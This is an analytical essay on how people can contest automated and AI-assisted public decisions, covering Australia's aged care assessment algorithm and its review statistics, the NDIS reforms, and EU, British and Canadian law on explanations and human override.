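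Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, considered the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026). *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a campaign petition, states that released emails show the department warned the minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would be unable to override the tool. A petition is a weak source for this claim, but the date fits the October papers.

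### The argument for applying one rule to everyone

Rae told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026). He was answering Monique Ryan, an independent member, who had asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). His statement is accurate, since the algorithm needs an assessor's answers to produce a result, but it does not address Ryan's complaint that experienced clinicians cannot change the result.

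Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, gave the Senate inquiry a better defence. Under the old system, assessors had wide discretion, and people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25% of approved home care packages were at the highest of the four levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. He said that some people received more than they needed and that $4 billion in allotted funds had gone unspent.

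There is a serious argument for not letting assessors override the classification. Money for aged care is limited, so a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people in another, who cannot appeal against a stranger's package. A fixed rule also protects people who are bad at arguing for themselves. If assessors could raise an applicant's classification whenever they thought it right, applicants with persistent families and sympathetic assessors would probably gain most.

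Pugh's figures only partly support the argument. An area with older or sicker residents should have more people at the highest level, so some of the gap between 25% and 60% may be justified. Unspent money can mean that people were given more than they needed, or that they could not find anybody to provide the care.

The algorithm also removes only one source of inconsistency. It gives the same class to everyone with the same answers, but two assessors can still answer differently about the same person, especially if one visits the person's home and the other telephones. The department could measure this by sending two assessors separately to a sample of people and comparing the resulting classes. If the classes often differed, a person's class would still depend partly on who assessed them, and this would be harder to see because a computer produced the final result.

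People who give the same answers also have the same needs only if the questions cover what matters. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no study has examined how well these integrated assessments predict the services people later use or how they fare. It also argues that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm uses the tests, since some errors may cancel out, but the department could check this with the assessment data it has.

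The department could keep assessments consistent without banning overrides entirely. It could require written reasons for them and publish how often each organisation used them and whether they raised or lowered a client's class. An organisation that raised half its clients by a class would then stand out. The department's system already asks for a reason and tracks use of the button, so most of what this requires is in place.

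### Correcting an answer and replacing a result

The government has since made several concessions, most of which let staff change what goes into the tool but not override its result. This limits which mistakes a person can get corrected.

The algorithm calculates a person's funding class from the assessor's answers. A correction replaces those answers with more accurate ones, and the algorithm recalculates the class. An override keeps the answers but assigns a different class, because an official thinks the algorithm's result is wrong for that person.

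Suppose an assessor visits an 84-year-old man on a good day and records that he can shower alone. His daughter has a hospital letter about two falls in the shower. The recorded answer was wrong, so he needs only a correction. Somebody can change the answer and run the algorithm again, which may move him up a class.

Now suppose that every answer about his neighbour is right. She can dress, cook and wash, but she has a disease that will probably take those abilities away within months, and the form records only what she can do today. With no error to correct, the assessor can either leave her in a class he believes is wrong or falsely record that she cannot dress herself. The false answer would get her the money, but it would also corrupt her file and the data the department uses to refine the algorithm. A ban on overrides therefore gives conscientious staff a reason to falsify records, and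 it would be hard to tell from the data how often they did.

Some real cases of this kind involved people with motor neurone disease, which destroys muscle control and often progresses fast. Liao writes that the tool repeatedly failed to classify rapidly deteriorating patients as urgent. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease, which in the notation above changed *f* for one diagnosis. They no longer depend on an assessor's discretion. The change doesn't help people with other fast-moving illnesses until the government adds those illnesses too.

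The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the class does not seem to match a person's needs. Assessors can use it to change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people with complaints, called this "a sensible approach" and asked for clarity about how to appeal.

The time limit for fixing an answer depends on who notices the mistake. A delegate who finds an error has 42 days from the original decision to request a correction, while the older person has 28 days from receiving the notice to request an internal review. If the daughter finds the hospital letter on day 35, she has to persuade the delegate to request a correction. A delegate who disagrees with the result but has found no error cannot challenge it herself. The department's prepared answer on what happens if a client,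 assessor or delegate disagrees with the outcome gives only one remedy, a review requested by the client or her registered supporter.

### What the first 989 requests for review show

People asked for 989 reviews in the five months after the launch, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by David Batt, an opposition member of parliament. They asked for 170 in all of 2024–25, so the monthly rate was about 14 times higher after the launch.

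The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and fewer than one in 1,000 led to a request. If assessors kept up the same pace after the launch, they completed about 83,000 in five months, and a little over 1% led to a request. This is a rough estimate, and the removal of the override cannot explain the whole increase, because a new Act and a new funding programme began on the same day. On this estimate, about 99% of people made no request, either because they accepted their result, did not know they could object or did not think it worth the trouble.

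By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. Liao lists the outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The listed outcomes add up to only 541. The other 65 may belong to a category that Liao left out, or somebody may have miscounted.

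Reviewers changed the decision in 132 of the 606 finalised requests, or 22%. Among the 224 requests in which the reviewer either affirmed or changed the decision, the share is 59%. Both figures are accurate, but 59% is more useful to someone wondering whether an objection has any merit, because a withdrawn request doesn't show whether the original decision was right. That figure is less certain because of the missing 65 requests. It would fall to 46% if reviewers affirmed the decision in all of them, and rise to 68% if they changed it in all of them.

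Even 46% would be high, but the tool's error rate across all cases should be lower, because people ask for a review when they think they have been badly treated. The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret. Some people may have received a new assessment that solved the problem, and others may have given up, died or moved into residential care. The department could publish the reasons for the withdrawals.

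Earlier figures showed the department changing a smaller share of decisions. Pugh told the Senate inquiry that it had finalised 181 of around 800 requests and reached a different decision in 24, or 13%. The comparable later figure, which also counts every finalised request, is 22%. If the department counted in the same way both times, it finalised another 425 requests between the two dates and changed 108 of those decisions, or 25%. Reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions, or the early batch may have contained a larger share of requests that staff could close quickly because the person had withdrawn or had no standing.

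The figures are also weak evidence about the formula, because the Rules bind an internal reviewer as they bind the delegate. A reviewer who finds every answer correct has to affirm the class. The 132 changes should therefore mostly be corrections of wrong or outdated answers, along with legal or procedural mistakes. A woman whose accurate answers produced too low a class would appear among the 92 affirmed decisions and be counted as evidence that the tool works.

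She would face the same obstacle at the Administrative Review Tribunal, because the Rules bind it too. To check her class, the tribunal would also have to obtain the equations in the third layer, which are missing from the Rules, or rely on the department to run the software again. According to Liao, Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, likens the tool to Robodebt. Robodebt collapsed because its method had no basis in law. The Rules prescribe much of this tool's method, so its critics are in a weaker position in that respect.

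### The Ombudsman's investigation and the Senate's bill

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026)). The Ombudsman published the report on 26 October, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises it. The report found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results. It also found that the department had not complied with Robodebt recommendations 17.1 (on review and disclosure) and 17.2 (on a body to audit automated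 decisions).

The report concluded that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". On 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, an official had written in an internal email about recommendation 17.1 that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair. Anyone who has the equations can follow them, unlike the workings of a self-learning model, but their simplicity does not help people who do not have them. Recipients of Robodebt debts were in the same position when the department did not disclose its division by 26.

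The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the email and three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result. Whether they can is a good test of disclosure, because an adviser who can reproduce the class can also find out which answer would have changed it.

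The department and its critics also disagree about whether the tool was tested. Liao reports Senate hearing evidence that the algorithm was never trialled before the launch. The department cites the 22,000 live trials of 2023 and the assessments of 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. So the department had tested the questions at length, but not the final arrangement, in which nobody could override the result.

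The Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so the most serious allegation remains open. The Greens, citing an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners*, say the tool was designed to under-assess need (Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026)). Ageing Australia, an industry body, has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These show that errors happen but not how common they are, and providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets. Independent clinicians could measure the error rate by assessing a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results.

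The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate had already passed one in July. The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 had the support of the opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, it would make three changes:

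- qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed it understated a person's needs or priority;
- decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used;
- anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment.

On this account, staff could only override a result upwards. That would protect applicants from an assessor who wants to save money, but it would raise costs and could bring back some of the regional differences that the government set out to remove. The notice requirement is cheaper and would help people whether or not anyone could override the result. If the letter listed the answers that led to class 3, the man's daughter would see "showers alone" and know which document to look for.

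Just before the vote, the government promised human intervention in "outlier" cases. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported on 2 July that a concession from Labor, the governing party, had not calmed the critics. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, argued that the special pathways proved the algorithm did not work. Her conclusion goes too far, because any general rule will fit some cases badly. But the concessions do weaken the claim that consistency requires everyone to accept the algorithm's result.

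The petition's organisers say the government is blocking the bill in the House of Representatives. When the Ombudsman reported in late October, assessors still had no power to replace a result. The department only "noted" the recommendation to give delegates that power and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The new route will still leave the woman with the fast-moving disease without a remedy if its reviewers can only send a case back with better answers.

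### Automatic cancellations of unemployment payments

In aged care, the law gives the delegate no choice about the class. The Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's system of penalties for unemployed people who miss appointments or other requirements, shows what can happen when the law gives officials a choice but the software doesn't allow for it. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. A change in the law had given decision-makers discretion, which required them to consider a person's circumstances before deciding whether to cancel, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically.

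A discretion is a choice that the law leaves to an official, usually by saying that the official "may" do something. A program that cancels every payment meeting certain conditions turns "may" into "must". The person affected would have struggled to notice this. Her letter could correctly state that she had missed her appointments and that the law permitted cancellation, without showing that nobody had asked whether she was in hospital at the time. If she appealed about the missed appointments, she could lose on the facts even though the cancellation was unlawful for a reason she had no way of knowing.

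Those cancellations were unlawful because the statute required a person to exercise the discretion. If parliament allows a computer to exercise it, a similar challenge becomes much harder.

### The disability scheme's new law

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. In August 2026 parliament passed a law to limit its cost. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported during the final debate that the bill largely kept the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of 37.8 billion dollars over four years.

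The bill on which Brennan, Sacher and Santow commented in May would also allow computer programs to make decisions that involve discretion or *evaluative judgement*, which means applying a broad standard to particular facts. The scheme's best-known standard of this kind is whether a support is "reasonable and necessary". Two careful officials can disagree about whether a second weekly therapy session meets it. A program can apply such a standard only if somebody first turns it into fixed conditions, or if a model imitates past decisions. Either way, a general choice made in advance replaces a judgement about one person, and that person needs to know what the choice was before they can argue that it does not suit them.

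Under the bill, the head of the agency that runs the scheme could override a computer's decision by replacing it with a different one, without having to find a wrong answer in the assessment. Aged care lacks this safeguard. But the power helps a participant only if someone who holds it looks at her case, and a right to request a review helps her more than an official's option to step in.

If the agency substitutes a new decision during an internal review, the participant also needs to know whether her review covers the new decision or whether she must apply again within a new time limit. A quick substitution helps a participant who gets what she asked for, but it can end a case before anyone rules on the program that caused the problem. This happened when the government recalculated Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt debt as zero after she sued.

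The bill would require the agency to publish its arrangements for automated decisions seven days ahead. That gives outside experts little time to test a program, but people would at least learn which decisions to ask about. How useful the notice is depends on whether the agency describes the calculation or only announces that a program will do it.

The agency's new planning method uses the I-CAN (Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs), a structured interview about how much help a person needs in different parts of life. The results help determine the person's budget. The most consequential dispute for appeals is whether the tribunal could still change a plan it found inadequate. Critics fear it could only send the plan back for another assessment.

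Suppose a participant receives a budget of 60,000 dollars and persuades the tribunal that she needs support costing 80,000. If the tribunal can change the plan, it awards her the 80,000 and the case ends. If it can only send the plan back, an assessor interviews her again with the same instrument, and the agency applies the same method to her answers. If the first assessor misunderstood her, the new assessment may fix the problem. But if the method gives too little weight to her kind of disability, she will probably receive about 60,000 again and have to appeal again.

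The tribunal should be free to send a plan back for a new assessment, because its members are not trained assessors, a participant's needs may have changed since the first interview, and a tribunal that awards its own figures can reintroduce the inconsistency that a common instrument is meant to reduce. But these reasons do not justify making a new assessment its only remedy, because merits review would then give a participant little more than judicial review does.

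## European and British law on decisions an AI recommends

Europe has more law on automated decisions than Australia or the United States, but its best-known rules apply only when no human takes part. In most cases where an AI proposes a decision, a human makes the final one. Suppose a benefits authority's AI system reads a care worker's claim and drafts a refusal, which an official looks over and signs. The care worker keeps some of her rights even though an official signed the refusal, but others depend on how much the official did before signing.

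### The Charter's duty to give reasons

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees good administration, which includes a hearing before an adverse decision, access to one's own file and a statement of reasons, whether a person or a program prepared the decision. But it binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies. According to Galetta and Hofmann's *Evolving AI-based Automation* (2023), national authorities owe people similar rights under the general principles of EU law. Those principles apply when a national authority carries out EU law. Someone refused a Schengen visa by a consulate can therefore invoke them, while a care worker claiming national unemployment pay usually has to rely on her own country's law.

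A 2020 visa case suggests what the EU principle could require when an official adopts someone else's conclusion. Dutch officials had refused two people visas because another member state objected, and the standard refusal form did not name that state. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the refusal must identify the objecting state and the specific ground for refusal, along with the essence of that state's reasons where appropriate. An official who refuses a visa because a system flagged the applicant is in a similar position. The Court has not yet extended the ruling to such cases, where complying would be harder because a consulate can ask another government for its reasons but may have no reliable way to find out why a model flagged someone.

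The Court has also restricted systems whose results a human must check. EU law allows authorities to screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann think this bans only technology that leaves people unable to review what information it used and how. They also think the Court was referring to final decisions made by AI. This second reading is doubtful because the passenger rules already required an official to check every match individually, so the software only proposed matches and did not make final decisions.

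### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. In the third, which is the usual one for public benefits, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the authorising law.

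Article 22 does not apply if the official who signed the care worker's refusal really considered it, but it probably does if the official signed without looking. The care worker seldom knows which happened. In guidance adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

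The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led the bank to refuse almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to question about the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

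The care worker can argue that the system's draft was the real decision because the official drew strongly on it. Her case differs from the loan applicant's in that the benefits authority may run the system itself, in which case it can answer her questions and there is no split between scorer and lender. But the Court's broader concern, that a person loses protection if the law treats the decisive step as mere preparation, applies equally to her. In practice, she may struggle to prove that the official drew strongly on the draft, and the Court set no threshold for how strong that reliance must be. Her argument is strong if officials changed only 4 of the last 1,000 drafts, but only the authority has that figure.

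### What an explanation must contain

If Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check, and the customer spent years trying to find out why.

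The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot require that trade secrets always override the customer's right to an explanation.

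The words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the ruling for an appeal, because they should rule out reasons that a second model writes afterwards to fit the result. The sentence about different data offers recourse, but it helps someone contest the result only if the company also states the figures it used.

The right to a copy of one's personal data, also in Article 15, does not depend on how much an official contributed. The care worker can use it to check the facts and scores the system held about her, but she may not get the system's reasoning. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for an internal note in which one immigration officer explained a draft decision to the colleague who would sign it. The Court held, under the GDPR's predecessor, that the facts about the applicant in the note were personal data but the legal analysis was not. A refusal drafted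 by an AI system serves the same purpose as the first officer's draft and note. If courts treat it the same way, she will have to seek the reasoning under national rules on access to the case file.

Article 22 may soon change, though the existing text still applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it from a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions to a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. The proposal would also let companies automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have taken it. It would keep the word "solely", so it would not help someone whose refusal an official signed. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate it with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize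 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, gives people a right to an explanation that is not limited to decisions based "solely" on AI output. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the organisation using the system to explain clearly what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

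Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that help examine visa and asylum applications. So the care worker could ask for an explanation even if the official had reviewed her file thoroughly. A separate provision requires authorities to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them. Without this notice, few people would know to ask for an explanation.

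An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. But it is unclear whether the GDPR right applies when an official signs the decision, so Article 86 adds most in those cases.

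Article 86 gives the person a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, and it does not mention the underlying records. A system listed in Annex III can also escape the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A supplier might invoke this exemption for an agent that only collects documents, even though the documents it fails to collect can decide a claim. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis concludes that Article 86 would not help a taxpayer accused of fraud by an algorithm, because Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. That exception belongs to the entry on credit scoring, but Annex III does not list ordinary tax assessment, so Article 86 probably still would not help the taxpayer.

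The larger problem in December 2026 is the timetable. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But a few days earlier, an amending regulation postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. According to a Council of the EU presentation from the negotiations, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The care worker therefore cannot yet use the right to an explanation.

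| Date | Position of a benefits authority |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86 applies in form, but no system yet counts as high-risk |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules on Annex III systems begin, and Article 86 takes effect for new systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems that public authorities use must also comply |

The last date, which also appears in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), covers systems in use before December 2027. They come under the Act sooner only if their design changes significantly. An authority that launches a system in November 2027 can have 32 months longer to comply than one that launches in mid-December, which is a reason to hurry a launch. A claimant refused in 2029 would also need to find out when the system was launched to know her rights.

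The postponement happened because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing them missed two deadlines and that only one standard had appeared by October. Companies and authorities would have had to comply without agreed methods. That is a good argument for delaying requirements on testing and design, but a much weaker one for delaying Article 86, since an authority doesn't need a technical standard to tell someone what part a system played in the decision to refuse her.

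### National courts that went further

Some national courts acted without waiting for EU legislation. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State ruled on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected nature nearby. Authorities relied on its results to grant permits, and environmental groups objected that they could not check those results.

The court accepted that partly automated decisions can become a black box. If one side knows how the software reached its result and the other doesn't, they are not equal before the court. The court therefore required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation, in full, in good time and on their own initiative. Outsiders must be able to assess them or have an expert do so. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the automated valuation of homes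 for tax. De Bellis traces the duty to Dutch authorities' ordinary obligations to give reasons and to prepare decisions with care.

This duty applies even when an official signs the decision, because it attaches to the calculation on which the decision rests. It also covers the problem that Idaho's recipients faced, where a formula treats everyone wrongly while each file looks correct. But disclosure cannot fix a harsh rule. When the Council of State decided AERIUS, it was still upholding the loss of whole years of childcare allowance over small shortfalls, although parents could work out how the tax authority had arrived at zero.

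Italy's Council of State reached a similar position in disputes over teaching posts. The algorithm used in a national recruitment plan sent some highly ranked teachers to provinces far from home while giving lower-ranked colleagues the posts they wanted. The ministry could not give the teachers a comprehensible reason. In April 2019 the court held that such an algorithm is a legal rule in mathematical form. It must therefore be "knowable", meaning that people can learn who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. A judge must be able to review all of this.

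In December 2019 the same court added two principles. An algorithm must not discriminate, and under the principle of non-exclusivity a human must be able to check, confirm or reject its result. The court also rejected suppliers' claims to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires. This is stricter than the Court of Justice's case-by-case weighing of trade secrets, and under it Idaho's recipients would not have had to argue over the assessor's copyrighted booklet. A law of September 2025 now limits AI in Italian public administration to a supporting role and makes a human solely responsible for the decision.

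An authority can satisfy the Italian non-exclusivity principle on paper by appointing someone with the power to reject results. Knowability takes more work to satisfy, but it protects the care worker even if the appointed person never rejects a result.

French legislation imposes comparable duties. An authority must tell people when it based an individual decision on an algorithm. On request, it must also explain how far it relied on the algorithm, which criteria the algorithm used and how it weighted them. These duties cover decisions that an official makes with an algorithm's help. De Bellis notes exceptions, such as when disclosure would hamper the prevention of offences, so someone accused of tax fraud might not get the source code. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience disappointing because details of a system often do little to explain one person's result.

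De Bellis's comparison of eleven legal systems suggests that people can already defeat the crudest notices under older law. Experts on each system considered the same invented case, in which a taxpayer receives a demand for more tax and a fraud penalty. The only reason given is an algorithm's finding, although the taxpayer's income and tax were the same as the year before. In Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain, the experts expected the demand to fail for lack of reasons. In Germany it could fail for lack of evidence, and in Estonia the tax authority would have to prove that the decision was accurate. These are predictions about an easy case, since a modern system would supply a page of fluent reasons and the taxpayer would have to show that they were wrong.

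### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. Other solely automated decisions are now generally allowed, but Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

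These safeguards apply to public authorities as well as companies, so a claimant whose benefits are refused entirely by computer has a clearer list of rights than under Article 22 of the EU's version. But Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, however much an AI system influenced it. An authority that adds a conscientious official to the process therefore removes four statutory rights from the claimant. That may be a fair exchange if the official catches mistakes, but the claimant gains little if the official, however diligent, cannot see what the system left out of the file.

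A person affected by a decision an AI recommended can still rely on Britain's ordinary law. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts often require reasons as a matter of fairness. Most benefit claimants can also ask a tribunal to review the merits of a decision. Fairness can also protect people from the misuse of data matching. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Home Office had treated mismatches between migrants' declared earnings and their tax records as dishonesty, and refused them settlement. The Court of Appeal held that it should first have told them of its suspicion and let them offer an innocent explanation. Officials had decided those cases, but the duty would be the same if software had found the mismatch.

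### The duty to inquire

Huq argues that another old rule can fill much of the gap in Article 22C. In *Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. Little time remained to select the pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister ordered the council to follow the plan, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably without their help.

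Huq extends this to AI. When a system materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry should cover the facts of the case and whether the system is reliable and suitable for the task. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. In the care worker's case, an official who had read every page of her file could still have acted unlawfully if nobody at the authority had checked whether the system could recognise an unsafe workplace as grounds for leaving.

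Courts leave authorities a great deal of discretion. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority primarily decides what to inquire into. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

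Two hypothetical cases illustrate where that line might fall. In the first, an authority buys a system and lets it draft thousands of refusals, relying on the supplier's brochure and never testing the system itself. That authority has a real chance of losing in court because it knows almost nothing about the system. In the second, an authority tested its system two years ago on claims from a different region and found that 90% of the drafts were right. It should have run a newer test, but a judge could easily find that doing so was desirable rather than legally required. A claimant in that authority's region may have received one of the wrong drafts, and *Tameside* would probably not help her.

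Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq discusses, doubts that the irrationality standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because as an authority relies more on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes more central and deciding without it becomes less rational. *Balajigari* supports part of Huq's argument, since the court also said that wide discretion makes it more important to have the relevant information.

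The Court of Appeal has accepted an argument similar to Huq's. In *Bridges* (2020), South Wales Police used facial recognition to search crowds for wanted people, and an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court held that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. Neither the officer's check nor the supplier's wish to keep its training data confidential excused this. The ruling shows that a British court can require an authority to examine its software even when a human looks at each result. However, it rests on equality law and concerns discrimination, so it does not establish a duty to check for every kind of error.

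Huq's argument leaves the claimant with a slow remedy. She would have to raise it in judicial review, find out what the authority knew about its system, and pay for a lawyer. Even if she won, the authority could test the system, find it adequate and refuse her again. For a claimant who can appeal to a tribunal, new evidence about her workplace is a quicker route. The duty to inquire matters more for decisions that can't be appealed this way, including most refusals of visitor visas, and for organisations that want an authority to test a system before it harms more people.

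### Is the existing law enough?

Some European administrative lawyers think the ordinary duty to give reasons is enough. They distinguish a legal explanation, which connects the facts to the statute, from a causal one, which describes how a brain or a program produced the result. When a Danish municipality refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, it must say why the illness does not meet the statutory condition. Nobody expects it to describe the caseworker's neurons or upbringing, and on this view it need not describe a model's weights either. The parent can challenge the stated ground, and if that ground is legally unsound, the decision is invalid whether a person or a program produced it.

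This position has advantages. The authority remains fully responsible and cannot blame a supplier. A person who suffers a serious loss gets fuller reasons, whether or not the authority used AI. Courts also have decades of experience with the standard, while a new right may take years to acquire a settled meaning, as the GDPR's right to "meaningful information" did.

The comparison with a brain fails for two reasons. A reviewer can ask an official whether she saw the doctor's letter and judge her answer, but a model's answer to the same question may be merely plausible text. An official's odd habit also affects only her own cases, while a fault in a model recurs in every file it handles, even though the reasons in each file can look adequate.

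Galetta and Hofmann take a middle position and think existing principles are sufficient if courts read them as requiring more. Under the EU's duty of care, an authority must decide on complete, accurate and reliable information. From this they infer that the authority's reasons should disclose that it used an automated tool, which databases the tool drew on and how the data relates to the final decision. They warn against software that constructs reasons from the output after the fact. They also do not accept a human signature as reassurance where the official cannot in practice double-check a largely automated procedure.

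Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) is more sceptical. It finds that the EU's duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear when institutions rely on AI, and it concludes that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. Article 86, which was added to the Act later, addresses part of this criticism, but it covers only the uses the Act lists, and the care worker cannot rely on it before December 2027.

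Which side is right depends on the ground the authority gives for its decision. If the authority writes "you had no contract with the childminder", the ordinary duty is enough, because the parent can produce the contract without knowing why the authority overlooked it. If it writes "the assessment places you in class 3", the ground is the system's output, and a person can dispute it only with the inputs and the method. The Dutch and Italian courts derived a right to that information from general principles, which shows that existing law can be extended to such cases. But they did so only after environmental groups and teachers had sued, and a claimant in a country without such a ruling would have to win one herself. A statute that requires authorities to disclose the inputs and method whenever the ground is a system's output would spare her that lawsuit.

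## The record an AI-proposed decision needs

A person can dispute the inputs and method behind a decision only if the authority has kept them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) did not keep all of them. Its officers decide applications for visas, study permits and work permits with the help of Chinook, an Excel-based program the department developed in 2018. When a court examined the practice in 2024, IRCC was deleting Chinook's output every day.

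### How Chinook displays a case

IRCC built Chinook because its main case system loaded slowly in offices around the world, according to court testimony reported in The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*. Chinook takes information from that system and arranges it in columns such as age and marital status. One module displays the applications, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt. A sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made officers 18 to 30% more efficient, according to IRCC's briefing for a parliamentary committee, *CIMM* (2022).

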